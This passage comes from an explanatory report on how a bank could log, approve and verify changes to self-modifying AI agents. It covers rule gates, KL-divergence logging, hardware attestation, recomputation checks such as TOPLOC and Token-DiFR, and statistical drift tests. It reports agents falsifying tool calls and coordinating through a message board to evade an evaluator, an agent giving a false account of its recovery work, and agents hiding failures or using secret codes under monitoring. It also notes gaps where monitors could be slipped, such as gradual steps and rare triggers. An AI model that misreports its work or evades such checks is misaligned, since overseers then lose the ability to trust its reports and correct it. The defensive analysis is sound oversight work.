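Δⱼ(i) > −0.05 for every replayed session i and every measure j

Suppose the mortgage assistant proposes a rule to state the early repayment charge in every answer. In a session where it had omitted the charge, the rule raises its task completion score from 0.40 to 0.70. In another session, about missed payments, the extra information makes the answer confusing and lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.80. The gate rejects the rule because a gain in one session doesn't offset a loss in another.

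This second condition had a large effect. Tayebati and colleagues ran four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on three sets of tasks. Based on replays, the gate accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 fixed the problem that had prompted them but made something else worse. A gate that tested only for the intended improvement would have accepted 631 rules, a third of which caused a known regression.

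The actual rate of harm is probably higher, because the gate checked at most two protected cases at a time. If a rule damages one in ten of the things an agent used to do well, two randomly chosen cases have only a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of revealing it, while fifty would have a chance of more than 99%.

The gate used replay to decide only 803 of the 2,306 proposals. For the others, it used a weaker test, checking whether the problem became less common over the next three sessions. This test had no protected cases, so it couldn't detect damage elsewhere. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible, the gate accepted all 70 proposed rules.

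Agents with the harness completed slightly more of their work than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The researchers did not test a version of the harness that accepted every proposed rule immediately, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the gate. The whole system cost 1.72 times as much to run and took about 1.7 to 7 times as long.

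A rule already affects the agent while it is being tested, because the gate can't measure a rule that isn't in force. During the weaker test, the agent does three sessions of real work under a rule nobody has approved. The bank could avoid this by running new rules only on copies of old conversations, but it would then have no test for problems it couldn't replay.

Individually acceptable rules can also cause harm together. In one series of tasks, an agent using the model GPT-5.6 Luna at first did slightly better than the version without the harness. By the last quarter of the tasks, its average number of rules had grown from 13 to 70 and it was doing slightly worse than that version, although every rule had passed the gate. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have conflicted or distracted the model, but they can't distinguish these explanations with their data. A separate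 check on the full set of rules did not prevent the decline, partly because it tested for larger drops in individual sessions.

Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't working against their design. They give it no tool that can edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored sessions or the record of accepted rules, but they don't defend against an agent that finds another way to preserve its behaviour or manipulates the evaluator. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case did something close to both, with their message board and falsified tool calls. The Self-Healing Harness is therefore good evidence that a gate can catch an agent's mistakes, but not that it can contain an agent that tries to avoid it. One of the researchers works at Capital One, a US bank, which according to the paper neither uses the method nor plans to.

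### Approving a range of changes in advance

Case-by-case approval becomes impractical when a system changes several times a day, as Cursor's Composer can. One alternative is to approve the kinds of change and the tests beforehand. US law has expressly allowed this for medical devices since December 2022, under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. Under the agency's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should describe the planned changes and the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without seeking approval again.

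Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Changes that the provider determined at the first conformity assessment and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

A plan like this reduces the number of approvals, but the operator still needs a record of every change to show that each one stayed within the plan. The plan works best for changes that people can describe beforehand, such as monthly retraining on new loan data with a minimum accuracy. The bank can't list the rules that an agent will invent next year. It could instead describe the gate and ask the regulator to approve any rule that passes, but the regulator might reasonably consider that too open-ended.

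US guidance on model risk at banks doesn't fit a model that updates its own weights in production. According to *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026), the guidance treats development, independent validation and use as successive stages, and assumes that the model in use is the one that was validated. It calls for continued monitoring, but for changes in the model's environment rather than in the model.

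### Logging weight updates past a threshold

Nagaraj proposes recording a weight update when the model's behaviour has moved far enough since the last log entry. The bank and an independent validator first agree on a fixed set of reference questions. After each update, a program compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to each possible answer:

δ = Σ p_old(y | x) × ln [p_old(y | x) / p_new(y | x)]

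Here x is a reference question, y is a possible answer, and the sum covers every answer to every question. This measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two versions behave identically on the reference questions.

Suppose there is one question, with three possible answers. The old version recommends a fixed rate with probability 0.50, a tracker rate with 0.30 and a talk with a loan officer with 0.20. After an update, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Then

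δ = 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.60) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.25) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.15) ≈ 0.021

The program adds up the values of δ as updates arrive. If Δₜ is the total after update t and Δₖ was the total at the last log entry, it writes a new entry when

Δₜ − Δₖ > ε

The validator chooses the threshold, ε. Each entry includes a hash of the model's state, the total movement and the time.

A second running total, C, decides when people have to get involved:

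Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + δₜ − κ)

The constant κ is the amount of movement expected from a normal update. A series of unusually large updates increases C, while small ones bring it back towards zero. If C reached a first threshold, the bank would have to run the new version in a 24-hour shadow test, where it answers real questions but customers don't see the answers. If C reached a higher threshold, a person would have to sign off on the change.

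With ε = 0.050, κ = 0.010 and a first threshold of 0.020 for C, four updates might look like this:

| Update | δ | Movement since last entry | Log entry | C | Shadow test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 | No | 0.011 | No |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.039 | No | 0.019 | No |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.054 | Yes | 0.024 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.002 | No | 0.016 | No |

Nagaraj measures behaviour because the size of a change in the weights is a poor guide to its effect. In one test, two changes to the weights were the same size, but one altered the outputs about 2.3 times as much as the other by this measure. In another, a model that didn't learn produced no log entries over 500 steps, a slow learner produced 29 and a fast one produced 128. These tests used a tiny program with 24 weights and three possible outputs. A language model can give far more answers, so an operator would have to estimate δ rather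 than calculate it exactly.

The total can also understate a gradual change. For small steps, δ grows roughly with the square of the step size, so splitting one change into ten equal steps in the same direction cuts the total to about a tenth. Split this way, the shift in the example would add about 0.002 instead of 0.021, and a model could change a lot before the total reached the threshold. Nagaraj acknowledges that the total measures activity, not distance from the validated version. The bank could avoid this problem by also comparing each new version directly with the validated one.

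The reference questions limit what the program can find. If an update changes answers about inheritance but no reference question mentions inheritance, δ may stay near zero. Nagaraj also proves that, for any finite sensitivity, some weight changes have effects too small for the method to detect. He concludes that monitoring can't replace periodic audits with direct access to the model.

A threshold is a sensible way to decide which updates need human attention, but it is less suitable for deciding which ones to log. In the table, a customer who got advice after update 2 used a version with no log entry of its own, so an investigator might be unable to identify that version later. Logging each small training step might be impractical, but a hash and a timestamp take up well under 100 bytes, so a bank could easily log every version that answers customers and use the threshold only for approvals.

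### Approval when AI writes and reviews the code

The procedure requires approval by someone other than the author. When one copy of an AI model writes a change and another copy reviews it, as often happens at Anthropic, it isn't obvious whether the reviewer counts as someone else. The second copy doesn't have access to all of the first one's reasoning, so it may catch careless mistakes, but it has the same weights and may have the same blind spots.

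Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of serious faults get past both. If they always miss the same faults, 10% still get through. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between. A model from another developer, a fixed test or a person would be more likely to notice different faults.

People can't review every change. If the number of changes rose eightfold, a reviewer who had 40 minutes for each would have five. It makes more sense to reserve human review for changes that could weaken other checks. At the bank, these would include changes to the permission rules, the recorder, the test questions, the signing keys and the gate. AI review and automated tests could cover changes such as a new layout for the product catalogue.

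When approval is automated, people make their decisions earlier. No person approved the 1,244 rules that the Self-Healing Harness accepted, but people chose the evaluator, the protected cases and the margin of 0.05. Those choices determined which rules were accepted, so the bank should put them through change control as well, with a named person responsible for each.

The log should also show what kind of approval a change received. An entry that reads only "approved" could mean that an engineer spent an hour reviewing the change, that an engineer clicked a button after ten seconds, or that a copy of the model that wrote the change approved it. The bank could record the reviewer's identity, the model version if the reviewer was an AI system, the test results the reviewer had, and when the review began and ended.

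## Checking the running system against its record

Suppose the bank's log lists version 8 of the model and prompt template 32 as the current parts of its mortgage assistant. Even if the entries are signed, witnessed and intact, the servers could be running something else. To rule that out, the bank or its auditor has to examine the servers or their answers. What they can find depends mostly on how much access they have.

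| Check | Access it needs | What the checker compares |
|---|---|---|
| File comparison | The files on the server | Hashes of the files with hashes in the log |
| Attestation | A signed message from the server's hardware | Hashes of the loaded software with a list of approved releases |
| Recomputation | The weights, and the exact input and output for some answers | The server's answers with the recorded version's calculations |
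| Black-box test | Permission to send questions | Today's answers with earlier ones, or with those of a trusted copy |

### Hashing the weights file

An auditor with access to a server can hash the weights file and compare the result with the hash in the log. If the two match, the file contains exactly the weights that the bank approved.

The check is quick enough to run every night. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and one processor core computes SHA-256 at 2 gigabytes a second, a reasonable assumption for a recent server. Hashing them takes 1,000 / 2 = 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes. If the storage supplies only 0.5 gigabytes a second, the check takes about 33 minutes because the processor waits for data. Several cores can share the work if the auditor hashes the file in pieces and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.

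The hash covers the file on disk, but the model runs from a copy in the AI chips' memory. The serving software often splits that copy across several chips and may convert the weights to another precision, so the copy's bytes no longer match the file's. To check the copy, an auditor would need a way to read the chips' memory and a reference copy converted the same way.

Some conversions are already repeatable. Liu and Tsai describe an existing tool, ggufpacker, that keeps the inputs to a model's compression constant and publishes confirmations that different machines produced the same file, bit for bit. It can't do this for most files in one common family of formats if they predate a fix to the compression software.

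The hash also leaves out the other five parts of the mortgage assistant. The bank can hash its prompt templates, settings, tool programs, serving software and harness code in the same way. To check the assistant's memory, a program has to hash each note separately and compare the result with the hash in the note's latest log entry. A note with no matching entry is an unlogged change. Hashing 100,000 notes of 500 bytes each, or 50 megabytes in total, takes a fraction of a second. The memory check is probably the most useful file check for finding unlogged self-modification, because memory is the part that the assistant ordinarily writes.

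All of this assumes that the hashing program reports correct hashes. An intruder who controlled the server could make it report the expected hash without reading the file. The auditor could copy the files to another machine and hash them there, but the intruder could supply unmodified copies. Stronger evidence has to come from something on the server that its software can't control.

### Hardware attestation

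Attestation uses a security chip, or a protected part of the main processor, to report which software a machine has loaded. It has three steps:

1. **Measurement.** Each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it and passes the hash to the chip. The chip combines it with the value already in a register: R ← H(R ‖ H(software)).
2. **Signature.** An outside verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with R, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
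3. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for the chip, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares R with the value that the approved software would produce.

The register works like a hash chain, so its final value depends on every piece of software and the order in which they started. If an intruder replaces the serving software, the operating system hashes the replacement before running it, and R no longer matches the expected value. The replacement can't restore that value, because software can only add to the register and can't set it. The random number prevents the intruder from reusing an attestation saved before the break-in.

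The measurement covers only the components that someone set up to be hashed. It might include the operating system and the serving software but not the weights, unless the serving software hashes them as it loads them. It also covers the software only as it was when loaded, so an intruder who exploits a flaw in the approved software can change the running program without changing R. Researchers have also shown that people with physical access to a server can defeat the protections of some hardware of this kind.

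Saved notes are a problem for attestation because the assistant writes them after the machine has started. The bank can instead attest the program that loads the notes. If the approved harness loads only notes that come with a proof of inclusion in the log, the attestation shows that a harness with this rule started on the server. If an agent removed the rule from the harness file, the measurement would change at the next start.

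### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service that Apple built for its users around attestation. When an iPhone or Mac runs an AI model itself, the user controls the device and researchers can inspect its hardware and software. Harder requests need larger models on Apple's servers, which users ordinarily can't control and researchers can't inspect. The service was meant to solve this problem.

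Apple promised to publish the software image of every production release, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2024). It also said that users' devices would send data only to servers that could attest to running publicly listed software. A request therefore depends on the following steps:

1. Apple adds a new release to an append-only public log.
2. A server attests to the software it has loaded.
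3. The user's device checks whether that software is in the log.
4. The device sends the request if it is, and otherwise sends nothing.

This ties the record to the running system more closely than an audit does, because an unlogged release gets no data, whereas an auditor might find it only months later. Browsers enforce Certificate Transparency in a similar way.

Outsiders still have to examine the releases, since a logged release can contain a flaw. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency, downloading each release and running it on a Mac. The company also published the source code of the component that checks attestations and the one that enforces the rule on users' devices, and it offered rewards for vulnerability reports, as SecurityWeek reported. The tools use demonstration models, so they are better suited to examining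 the code than to testing the answers users get.

Users also have to trust Apple in several roles, because it makes the phones and servers and publishes the log. Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing for WhatsApp, in April 2025. In its design, the phone compares the server's measurement with a ledger kept by a third party, which makes it harder for Meta to approve a release quietly.

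The bank could apply the same rule without involving its customers' phones. Its gateway could send conversations only to model servers whose measurements matched a logged release. The provider would have to offer attestation and publish the expected measurements, and the bank could require both in the contract.

### Why recomputed answers differ

If the bank has a copy of the weights but can't inspect the provider's servers, it can check a sample of answers by running the recorded version on the recorded inputs and comparing the results with what the provider returned. If the calculations always gave identical results, any difference would mean something had changed.

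In practice, small rounding differences interfere with this check. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 at each step. Adding the small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers at a time, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests are being processed together.

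These differences can change the text, and once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model that always chose its most probable token answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), repeating a calculation with the same model and input gave the same tokens in 16 of 20 cases.

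The verifier avoids this by giving the model the original prompt and the provider's whole answer, instead of having it write a new one. For each token, it calculates what the recorded version would have done after the preceding tokens. A rounding difference at token 20 then has little effect on the comparison at token 21. This is also faster than writing an answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput gain at three to five times.

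### TOPLOC and DiFR

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models tested, produces 4,096 of them for each token. Rounding affects the small ones most, so the provider keeps only the 128 largest, and only once every 32 tokens. It packs them into 258 bytes and sends them with the answer. The verifier recalculates the activations and counts how many of the 128 differ in rough size.

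| What the provider ran | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model and prompt, on various chips and software | At most 28 |
| The right model, with an added instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| The right model, with an added instruction to avoid certain topics | At least 74 |
| The right model, with an added instruction to advertise vitamins | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

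The limit for passing was 38 mismatches, along with two limits on smaller differences. The test made no errors, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the errors in their own experiments. The gap between 28 and 67 is wide, though, so the result doesn't depend on the exact limit. They expect minor changes to a prompt and slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

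The result on added instructions is the most relevant to self-modification. Suppose the mortgage assistant's harness loads an unlogged note with an instruction to recommend one mortgage. The bank's log contains the customer's question and the system prompt but not the note. When a verifier runs the right model on the logged input, the activations should differ from the provider's, much as they did with the taco instruction. A mismatch would show that the logged input was incomplete or that something else had changed, though it wouldn't reveal what was in the note.

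At 10,000 conversations a day and 500 tokens each, the assistant would produce about 40 megabytes of TOPLOC data a day, so storage is not an obstacle. The AI company Prime Intellect, where most of the researchers worked, has since used the method to train a model on computers it didn't control. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), verification was up to 100 times faster than generation. The people supplying the computers didn't know which answers the company would check, so they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

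Matching activations don't show that the model wrote the answer. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider could get the text from somewhere else and then run the right model over it to produce the right activations. Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks how the model chose each token. Models usually choose with some randomness. If the provider and verifier use the same random seed, both can calculate the same noise, and the model picks the token with the highest total:

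zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is the noise and T is the temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses. Suppose T = 1 and the answer so far reads "I would suggest a".

| Next word | Model's score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 |
| tracker | 4.60 | 0.69 | 5.29 |
| variable | 3.00 | 0.10 | 3.10 |

In one example, the verifier expects the token "fixed". If the provider's answer has "tracker" instead, the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could explain, but "variable" gives a gap of 2.20, which rounding can't plausibly explain. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens. When the provider followed the agreed set-up, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so the evidence comes from the few that don't match.

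Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, a score on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens when the provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits each. A subtler change, compressing the model's temporary working data, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Setting the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect in one of the three models when the provider and verifier used different chips, but the method worked well for all three when the provider and verifier had matching set-ups.

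A random sample is enough to find a widespread change. If a provider used a cheaper model for 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 answers would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. A change that affects a single customer is unlikely to appear in any sample, but the bank can still recompute that customer's conversation after a complaint if it kept the full input, the settings and the seed.

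Both methods need the weights, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to customers. A bank using one of their models would have to rely on the company, or an auditor with access to the weights, to run the check. Anyone can check an open model at temperature zero, where no seed is needed, but a dishonest provider could run the right model only for requests at that setting.

### Exact matches and mathematical proofs

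A tolerance for rounding also gives a dishonest provider some room to hide small changes. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that this tolerance is often unnecessary. Common serving software gives identical results when it runs under the same conditions, including how it groups requests, and avoids certain operations whose order can vary. With a record of those conditions, a verifier can reproduce the output bit for bit. Cankaya also imitated several types of NVIDIA chip in software, so the verifier didn't need identical hardware. The rounding errors are then evidence of which chips and software the provider used.

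The log would also need to record how the server grouped each customer's request with others, which few operators otherwise have a reason to do. Providers can also prevent the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have added modes that give repeatable results. Its own design generates tokens quickly, then checks them and redoes any that don't match.

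Recomputation can also test a record of training. If version 8 is logged as version 7 fine-tuned on a certain dataset, a verifier could repeat some of the training steps and compare the resulting weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that the numerical differences remained small, though they grew as the verifier recomputed longer stretches at once. A match would be evidence that the weights were produced as logged, which a hash of the final file can't provide.

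A provider could use a cryptographic proof to show that a committed set of weights produced an output, and a customer could check the proof without having the weights. The process is still too slow to be practical. *Seal, Then Sample*, which covers models with up to 70 billion weights, reports about 13.9 hours for a single inference and 46 seconds to verify it. Nearly all of the 13.9 hours went on running the model in the form that the proof requires, while sealing the calculation and making the proof took 21 minutes.

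Even then, the proof covered only five of the 163 chunks of the calculation. If a provider cheated in one chunk and the five were chosen at random, the chance of catching it would be 5/163, or about 3%. If it cheated in half of the chunks, the chance would be about 97%.

### Model Equality Testing

An ordinary customer can usually only send prompts and read answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test that uses only this access to check whether a service and a trusted reference give answers with the same probabilities. The customer collects several answers to each prompt from both. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same service at an earlier date.

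The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose that, in answers of 50 tokens, two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree at 12, and one of each agree at only 9. Apart from a scaling factor, the distance between the two groups is

12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6

If both groups came from the same model, answers would agree as often across the groups as within them, and the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the distance and repeats this many times. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

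In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at detecting a modest reduction in precision, from 32 to 16 bits. It could also detect light fine-tuning on code from answers unrelated to code, which suggests that training on one subject shifts a model's answers on others.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer a model. The endpoints came from nine companies and offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The researchers designed the test to raise a false alarm no more than about 1% of the time, so they would have expected fewer than one false alarm in 31 tests. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

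Compression, a watermark or an error in a setting could each cause an endpoint to be flagged, and the test can't tell these causes apart. A flagged endpoint therefore wasn't necessarily worse, and its owner hadn't necessarily deceived anyone. Only two of the companies had disclosed changes that could alter the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says none of the companies learned of the results before publication.

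A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models and found that one service's GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from the official version's. According to the study, passing doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

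A bank would want to test far more often than once a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to test. Some services return the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens along with its answer. The researchers send a single letter, "x", ask for a single token and record those probabilities. After ten requests, they compare the averages with those from an earlier date, using the same kind of shuffling as Gao and colleagues.

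One comparison of methods used 290 versions of five small open models, altered by fine-tuning, adding noise or removing weights. Some of the changes were tiny, such as a single step of fine-tuning.

| Method | Average AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

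The cost advantage is clear, but the margins of error for the last two AUC scores overlap. Every method had trouble detecting fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. This weakness is relevant to self-modification because SEAL used such adapters to train a model on its own output.

The researchers also tracked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. At the six companies where changes were most frequent, they found 36 likely changes on 147 endpoints, a little over one per endpoint per year. They don't know what caused each change. It could have been new weights, a new prompt or new hardware.

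Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, returned the probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. They call these border inputs. If d is the difference between the two tokens' scores and T is the temperature, the probability of the leading token is

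p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens tied for first place each have a probability of 50%. If a slight change to the weights moves d, the gap between their logits, from 0 to 0.02, the leading token's probability rises to 88%, which a few dozen requests would reveal. On an ordinary prompt, the same change might move d from 1.00 to 1.02, and the model would give the leading token practically every time both before and after.

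To find border inputs, the tester sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. In tests on altered models, the method performed about as well as probability tracking and cost a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only the text. The researchers also tried it on 131 live endpoints.

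Neither test would detect a note in one customer's file, because the harness wouldn't load that note for the tester. The tests can detect changes to the weights, the serving software and a prompt that applies to everybody.

### What a thousand test prompts can find

The bank may care less about whether the model changed than about whether its advice got worse. Suppose it sends the assistant the same 1,000 test prompts in March and June, and the share of acceptable answers falls from 90% to 87%. Treating the two runs as independent, the average share is 0.885, and the standard error of the difference is

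√(0.885 × 0.115 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0143

The fall is therefore 0.03 / 0.0143 ≈ 2.1 standard errors. The usual threshold is 1.96, so the bank could only just conclude that the assistant had changed. If the true fall was three points, a test of this size would miss it almost half the time. The threshold also allows a 5% error rate, so a bank that ran the test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year.

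Because the prompts are the same, the bank can get stronger evidence from the same two scores by comparing the answers one by one. If 40 answers went from acceptable to unacceptable and 10 went the other way, the difference is (40 − 10) / √(40 + 10) ≈ 4.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real change.

Rare behaviour is much harder to detect. If one input in a million triggers a harmful answer, 1,000 random prompts have about a 0.1% chance (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including one. The bank would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. With 10,000 conversations a day, its customers would encounter the trigger about once every 100 days. A deliberately chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, might never occur in random tests.

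If the trigger came from altered weights, a weights hash would reveal the change immediately, no matter how rarely the trigger had an effect. Probability tracking might also reveal it, because training usually shifts a model's probabilities on unrelated prompts. If the trigger was in a saved note or a tool, the bank would have to compare those files with the log.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A system's behaviour can change without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that reduced the quality of Claude's answers in August and September of that year. These faults are separate from the Claude Code problems of spring 2026.

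| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | A wrong setting sometimes made unsuitable tokens likely, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August | New code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

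Anthropic blamed "infrastructure bugs alone", which implies that the weights stayed the same. If so, a nightly hash of the weights would have matched every time without revealing the bugs. Attestation probably wouldn't have helped either, because the servers were running software that the company had chosen to release.

Recomputation would have had a better chance of catching the bug. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar fault, in which the model picked one of its top few tokens at random 1% of the time. Their method detected it in Llama 3.1 8B, though in a larger model the simplest version of the score missed the mildest form of the fault. The verifier would have needed a reference without the bug, because if Anthropic had recomputed answers with the same compiler on the same chips, the check might have reproduced it.

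Anthropic's ordinary tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The misrouting would have been hard to detect anyway, since at first it affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all eight answers had changed from acceptable to unacceptable, the score would have fallen by 0.8 percentage points, well within the normal variation between runs.

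On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the misrouting much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Users' complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but the company didn't immediately connect the two. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

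Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and withdrew the other faulty changes between 2 and 12 September. It said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

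## What a missing or false log implies

A two-hour gap in the mortgage assistant's log, or a note in the assistant's memory with no matching log entry, does not by itself show that anyone did anything wrong. What the bank can infer depends on the kind of fault, how often its logging fails for ordinary reasons, and which other records survive.

### Four faults and their explanations

Each fault in the table has innocent and guilty explanations. The guilty party could be an employee, an intruder or the assistant itself.

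| What the investigator finds | Innocent explanations | Guilty explanations | Evidence that helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever kept a log | The designers didn't think of the memory as something to log; a contract ruled out keeping the data | Somebody turned logging off, or left it out to avoid creating evidence | Design documents; the history of the logging settings; whether the bank logs similar parts |
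| The log has a gap | A crash, a full disk, a reset, the end of a retention period | Somebody stopped the recorder or deleted entries | Heartbeats; event numbers; logs from other programs on the same machine; backups |
| The log has changed since the recorder wrote it | A damaged disk, a move to a new database, a proper deletion of personal data | Somebody rewrote an entry to hide or invent an event | Roots held by witnesses; a logged deletion request; whether the new text makes sense; whose account made the edit |
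| The log is intact but describes something that did not happen | A software bug, a test event sent to the live log, an attempt logged as a success | A person or an agent supplied a false entry | The file or account that the event should have changed; another party's records; whether the errors all favour one side |

An auditor has to look for an event's effects, because hashes and witnesses can't expose an entry that was false when the recorder received it. If an entry records that the assistant saved a note at 14:10, the memory store or a backup should contain that note.

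The timing of a gap can mislead an investigator. The assistant's log gains about 140 entries a minute, so every gap will start just after some event, and one that starts just after an unapproved change may look more suspicious than it is. The timing is stronger evidence if the bank decided beforehand which events would count, such as a change to the permission rules.

### How much suspicion a gap justifies

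Bayes' rule gives the probability of tampering once a gap has turned up. If T means tampering, N means no tampering and G means a gap, then

P(T | G) = P(G | T) × P(T) / [P(G | T) × P(T) + P(G | N) × P(N)]

P(T) is the prior, the probability we assign to tampering before looking at the log. Suppose tampering occurs on 1% of days and leaves a gap 80% of the time. The probability that a gap came from tampering then depends on how often the system loses records by accident. These are the expected numbers for 10,000 days, with invented rates.

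| | Accidental gaps on 5% of days | Accidental gaps on 0.1% of days |
|---|---|---|
| Days with tampering | 100 | 100 |
| Tampering days with a gap | 80 | 80 |
| Other days with a gap | 495 | About 10 |
| Share of gaps that involve tampering | 80 / 575 ≈ 14% | 80 / 90 ≈ 89% |

A two-hour gap in a bank's log is strong evidence of concealment if the bank's logging is usually reliable, but only weak evidence if it isn't. An operator therefore has reason to fix minor faults in its recorder even if it never needed the lost entries. A careless operator always has a plausible excuse for a gap, so a regulator has reason to penalise frequent gaps even when each one was probably an accident.

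The prior probability of tampering matters as much as the logging system's reliability. If tampering occurs on only one day in 10,000, a gap in the more reliable system's log implies about a 7% chance of tampering instead of 89%. Few operators could say which prior is closer to the truth, so it would be unwise to accuse anybody based on a gap alone.

More evidence can change the probability of tampering a lot. Suppose every other program on the machine stopped logging at the same moment, and that this happens in 60% of accidental gaps but only 5% of those that involve tampering. That divides the odds of tampering by 12, so the probability falls from 89% to about 40%. If only the memory log stopped, the probability would rise.

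With these figures, a day without a gap lowers the chance of tampering from 1% to about 0.2% in both systems, but doesn't rule it out. The remaining risk comes from the 20% of tampering that leaves no gap, and this share would grow if intruders learned to replace entries instead of deleting them.

### False entries and intent

A false entry is usually stronger evidence of intent than a missing one. Disks and networks often lose data, but a failing disk is very unlikely to produce a readable record of J. Okafor approving a note at 14:10. Somebody had to supply those details, and if they fit the rules an auditor would apply, the writer may have chosen them with the auditor in mind.

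Software bugs can produce false entries that look normal, which weakens the inference from a false entry to intent. Language models weaken it further. Replit's agent wrote a fluent, false account of what it could recover, and nobody established that it was trying to deceive its user. A false entry is therefore stronger evidence of intent in a record that the harness normally writes from the events it captures than in the model's summary of its work.

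A pattern of false entries is better evidence than a single one. Suppose the bank finds 12 false entries, and all of them hide unapproved notes. If honest errors were equally likely to hide an unapproved note or to flag a harmless one, the chance that all 12 would hide unapproved notes is 0.5¹², or about 0.02%. That would make random error implausible, but a single bug that always marked notes as approved could still explain the pattern. To rule out such a bug, the bank would have to run the same code on notes where a false approval brought no advantage.

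An investigator can ask an employee about motive and look for messages, payments or earlier lies. An AI agent may leave written reasoning, but that reasoning may not describe what caused its behaviour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this mismatch well established and adds that monitoring the reasoning may push agents to communicate in secret codes. In multi-agent systems, the planning is also spread across many conversations, so no single log contains all of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents can produce reports that conceal their failures.

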